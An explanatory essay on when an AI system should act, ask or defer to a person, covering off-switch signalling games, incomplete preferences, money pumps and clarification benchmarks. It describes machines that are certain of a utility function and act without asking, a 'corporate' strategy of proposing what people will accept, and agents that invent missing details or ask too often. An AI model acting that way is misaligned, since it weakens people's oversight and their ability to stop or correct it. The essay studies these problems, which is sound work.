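Holding back can also lose value. If routes P and R share their first stretch of road, a delivery robot may be able to drive it before anyone has to decide. Otherwise, holding back means waiting. If waiting loses 1 point and the person then picks the best route, the total loss is 1 point, while leaving at once on P could lose 4. If waiting lost 5 points, leaving on P would have the smaller worst-case loss. The designers should therefore score waiting like any other option instead of assuming that it is safe.

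Step 2 looks only one question ahead, so it can give up too early when the choice takes two questions to settle.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recast this game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message.

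The person knows their own utility function, while the machine has only a probability for each possible function and a measure of how error-prone the person is. The person's message is a record of their choices, which the machine uses to update its probabilities. It can then carry out a new proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to the person, who approves or stops the proposal. In one example, the machine helps a retailer's employee decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back.

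The machine's payoff is the person's utility, so the person normally has no reason to send it a false message. The exception is someone who foresees their own mistake and wants the machine to work around it.

Suppose the proposal is P, the status quo is R, and the machine considers two weightings equally likely.

| Machine's move | Value with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Value with weights (0.1, 0, 0.9) | Average |
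|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out P | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.75 |
| Keep R | 4.8 | 8.4 | 6.60 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 6.1 | 8.4 | 7.25 |
| Defer to someone who errs one time in five | 5.84 | 7.8 | 6.82 |

Deferring to a person who never errs is always optimal, because averaging the higher value from each column can't give less than the average of either row. If the person sometimes errs, the machine has to weigh their mistakes against its own ignorance. In this example, it gains by deferring as long as the person errs less than about 30 per cent of the time.

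The gain disappears if the machine is certain which weighting is correct. If it is sure of the second, it expects 8.4 from keeping R and less from deferring to anyone who might err. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this also holds when the machine is wrong. If it is sure of the first weighting but the second is correct, it carries out P without asking and the person loses 3.

A penalty for each message makes deferring even less attractive. At a penalty of 0.5, the machine would still defer to the person who never errs, but not to the one who errs one time in five. A machine with no uncertainty would then never defer, even to someone who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise messages. The penalty is hard to set because comparisons don't fix the scale of a utility function. An earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem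 as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), therefore defines it as a fraction of the value of the status quo.

### When people have to pick

The game so far gives the person a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues then ask what happens if the person has several and must still choose between options that they can't compare. Their argument has five premises:

1. The person has two utility functions in mind. P is better on one and R is better on the other.
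2. The questionnaire accepts only "P" or "R".
3. To answer, the person averages the two utilities, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next.
4. The person therefore sometimes picks P and sometimes R. A machine that assumes a single utility function has to treat these reversals as errors.
5. A machine that is certain of the utility function never gains by deferring to someone who makes errors.

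So the machine stops deferring to a person who has made no mistake. The fourth premise follows from a formula. Let d₁ and d₂ be P's lead over R on each utility, m its lead at the average weight, and k the standard deviation of the weight. The chance of picking P is then approximately

Φ(m / (k·|d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The denominator acts as the size of the person's apparent error, and it grows when the two utilities conflict.

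For example, suppose the two utilities have weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9). P scores 6 higher than R on the first utility and 3 lower on the second. If the person gives the first utility a weight of 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, P scores 0.6 higher than R on average and the person picks P over R about 75 per cent of the time. They always pick P over S, because P is better on both utilities. A machine that is certain of the averaged utility treats every choice of R over P as a mistake, so it carries out P without asking.

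The fifth premise limits the conclusion. A machine that keeps probabilities over utility functions can still gain by deferring, so forced choices weaken the case for deferring but don't always remove it. The third premise is an assumption about psychology. Someone who always used the same weight would look consistent, and the machine would have no evidence that the choice had been difficult.

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons by making people pick one of two responses. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". The narrower criticism that it hides why people's answers vary is easier to defend. If someone picks P three times in four, the data could reflect a slight preference, carelessness or a conflict between two values, and the machine should behave differently in each case. Repeated comparisons could help to distinguish these causes, since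 under this model people don't reverse their choices when one option is better on both utilities, however small its lead. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would take much less effort.

If the machine accepts that answer, its payoffs become lists of utilities, and one move beats another only if it is better on every utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no move then beats deferring to a person who makes no errors. This is weaker than the earlier result that deferring is optimal. If the machine knows that P and R are incomparable, no move beats carrying out P either. Benavoli and colleagues say the machine remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but this is an additional rule, and it gives the decision to whoever set the status quo, which here is R.

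### A series of permissible swaps

A less passive rule would let the system take any option that isn't necessarily worse than another available one. Suppose it holds P⁺ = (9.5, 2.5, 5.5), the improved version of P. R is not necessarily worse than P⁺, so the system may swap P⁺ for R. P is not necessarily worse than R, so it may then swap R for P. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with half a point less on every criterion than it started with.

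Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. Gustafsson (2022) acknowledges in *Money-Pump Arguments* that nothing forces the system to make the second swap. He argues that the mistake is the first swap, which can't lead to anything better than P⁺ and might lead to P. A system that looks ahead this cautiously keeps P⁺.

Caution fails in a longer sequence, however. Let P⁻ and R⁻ be slightly worse versions of P and R, and suppose the system knows that it will face four choices:

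1. Take P, or go on.
2. Take P⁻, or go on.
3. Take R, or go on.
4. Keep P⁺, or take R⁻.

At the fourth choice, the system may take either option. At the third, it therefore takes R, since continuing could end with R⁻ and can't end with anything better than R. The second choice is then effectively between P⁻ and R, and again either is permissible. So at the first choice the system takes P, because continuing could end with P⁻ and can't end with anything better than P. It could have kept P⁺ by refusing every offer.

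One reply comes from Thornley (2023), who proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping P⁺ for R, the system must then refuse P. In the longer sequence, it can't take R⁻ after refusing R, or P⁻ after refusing P, so if it goes on at the first choice, it can end up only with R or P⁺.

Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences if three conditions hold: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its later choices. Necessary preferences are transitive, but an assistant often won't know what it will be offered next.

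A drawback of the policy is that two systems with the same compatible set and the same options, R and P, may have to behave differently because one of them used to hold P⁺. Gustafsson objects that P⁺ is no longer available, so giving it up is a sunk cost that shouldn't affect the choice.

Another worry is that the policy slowly turns incomplete preferences into complete ones. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a similar rule avoids sure losses, and argues that it doesn't make preferences complete if the agent foresees its possible choices. If unexpected options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the preferences can become. In the discussion of that work, John Wentworth objects that once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the choice doesn't reveal a preference,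 since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

Wentworth is right that the person will see a system that has picked R and now refuses P, but Petersen is also right that the refusal doesn't mean the person prefers R. The system should therefore record "I swapped P⁺ for R" separately from the person's own statements, and drop the restriction if the person asks for P.

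A stricter rule would allow only swaps for something necessarily better. It prevents the loss without requiring any memory, but it can also block gains. A system that holds P would refuse R, even if it could then exchange R for P⁺.

The permissive rule also has a problem with gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains P and which contains R. The system can take the first box as it is, or the second with half a point added on every criterion. However the coin lands, neither box is necessarily better, so a rule that checks each outcome separately permits taking the first. But the second box has the same chances of containing P or R, always improved, and its average value is 0.5 higher under every compatible function. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent must prefer the second box in cases like this. A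 system that applies necessary preference to whole gambles will prefer it.

### The objection from paralysis

Critics can say that such a system will either pester people or do nothing. If the family of value functions is wide, few options are best under all of them. Benavoli and colleagues expect machines to defer more often when people have several utilities, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. They also describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the machine proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept instead of what would help them most. This leads to many messages, which are profitable for companies that charge for use.

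Step 2 limits the number of questions, because each one must lower minimax regret by more than c, whatever the answer. If the regret starts at 4 and c is 0.2, the person will answer fewer than 20 questions, and in the running example one is enough. Answers about weights also apply to later decisions with the same criteria.

Some theoretical work supports asking less over time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that may make errors it can't undo and can ask a mentor what to do. It asks in situations unlike any it has met. They prove that the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps on which the agent asks can both approach zero.

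The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one carries over to others nearby. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a related proof that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, so such assumptions are essential. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the average shortfall allowed by the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10. The model also assumes that the mentor always demonstrates one action, so it doesn't cover a mentor who can't choose.

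Limiting the questions therefore answers only half of the objection. If the person's values don't rank P and R, a limit only brings the system to step 3 sooner. For a small, reversible decision, the person could agree in advance to accept either option, and the system could then use the permissive rule and keep a record of the options it has turned down. If the decision is serious or irreversible, the procedure is meant to hand it back to the person, although they may still find that a burden.

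The designers can also make the system look decisive by raising r or c. With r at 4, the system takes P immediately and never learns that the person might have wanted R. The person's comparisons don't determine either number, so the people affected should have a say in both.

### How often systems ask

Benavoli and colleagues tested deferral on 1,000 simulated people, who each gave 30 comparisons, including some errors. A machine that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. Three others kept probabilities, each calculated in a different way. They did defer, and they differed little in how often they chose each move. These results agree with the theorem, but every simulated person had a single utility function, so the expected rise in deferral when a person has several remains untested.

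Studies find that language models sometimes ask for clarification too often and sometimes too rarely. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given only instructions either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one benchmark in which ten models asked too rarely, especially in longer conversations, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking.

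An Anthropic study found that, in ordinary use, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This finding doesn't show whether the answers improved the agent's work.

Newer methods try to ask only questions whose answers will be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's next actions, which resembles step 2. Li and colleagues reward a model for questions whose answers make the known correct response more probable, and separately for asking when a query is ambiguous. Their model beat the strongest competing method on three benchmarks, although that method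 used a larger model.

This training needs a correct response and a label marking each query as ambiguous or clear. These exist when a user has left out a date or a file name, but not when someone can't choose between P and R because their values don't rank them. A model trained this way could learn to keep asking that person for a fact that doesn't exist. None of these studies measures how often a system that keeps a compatible set would act, ask or hold back with real people, or how much loss each question would prevent. A useful trial would let participants answer "I can't compare these" and then check whether the system stops asking.
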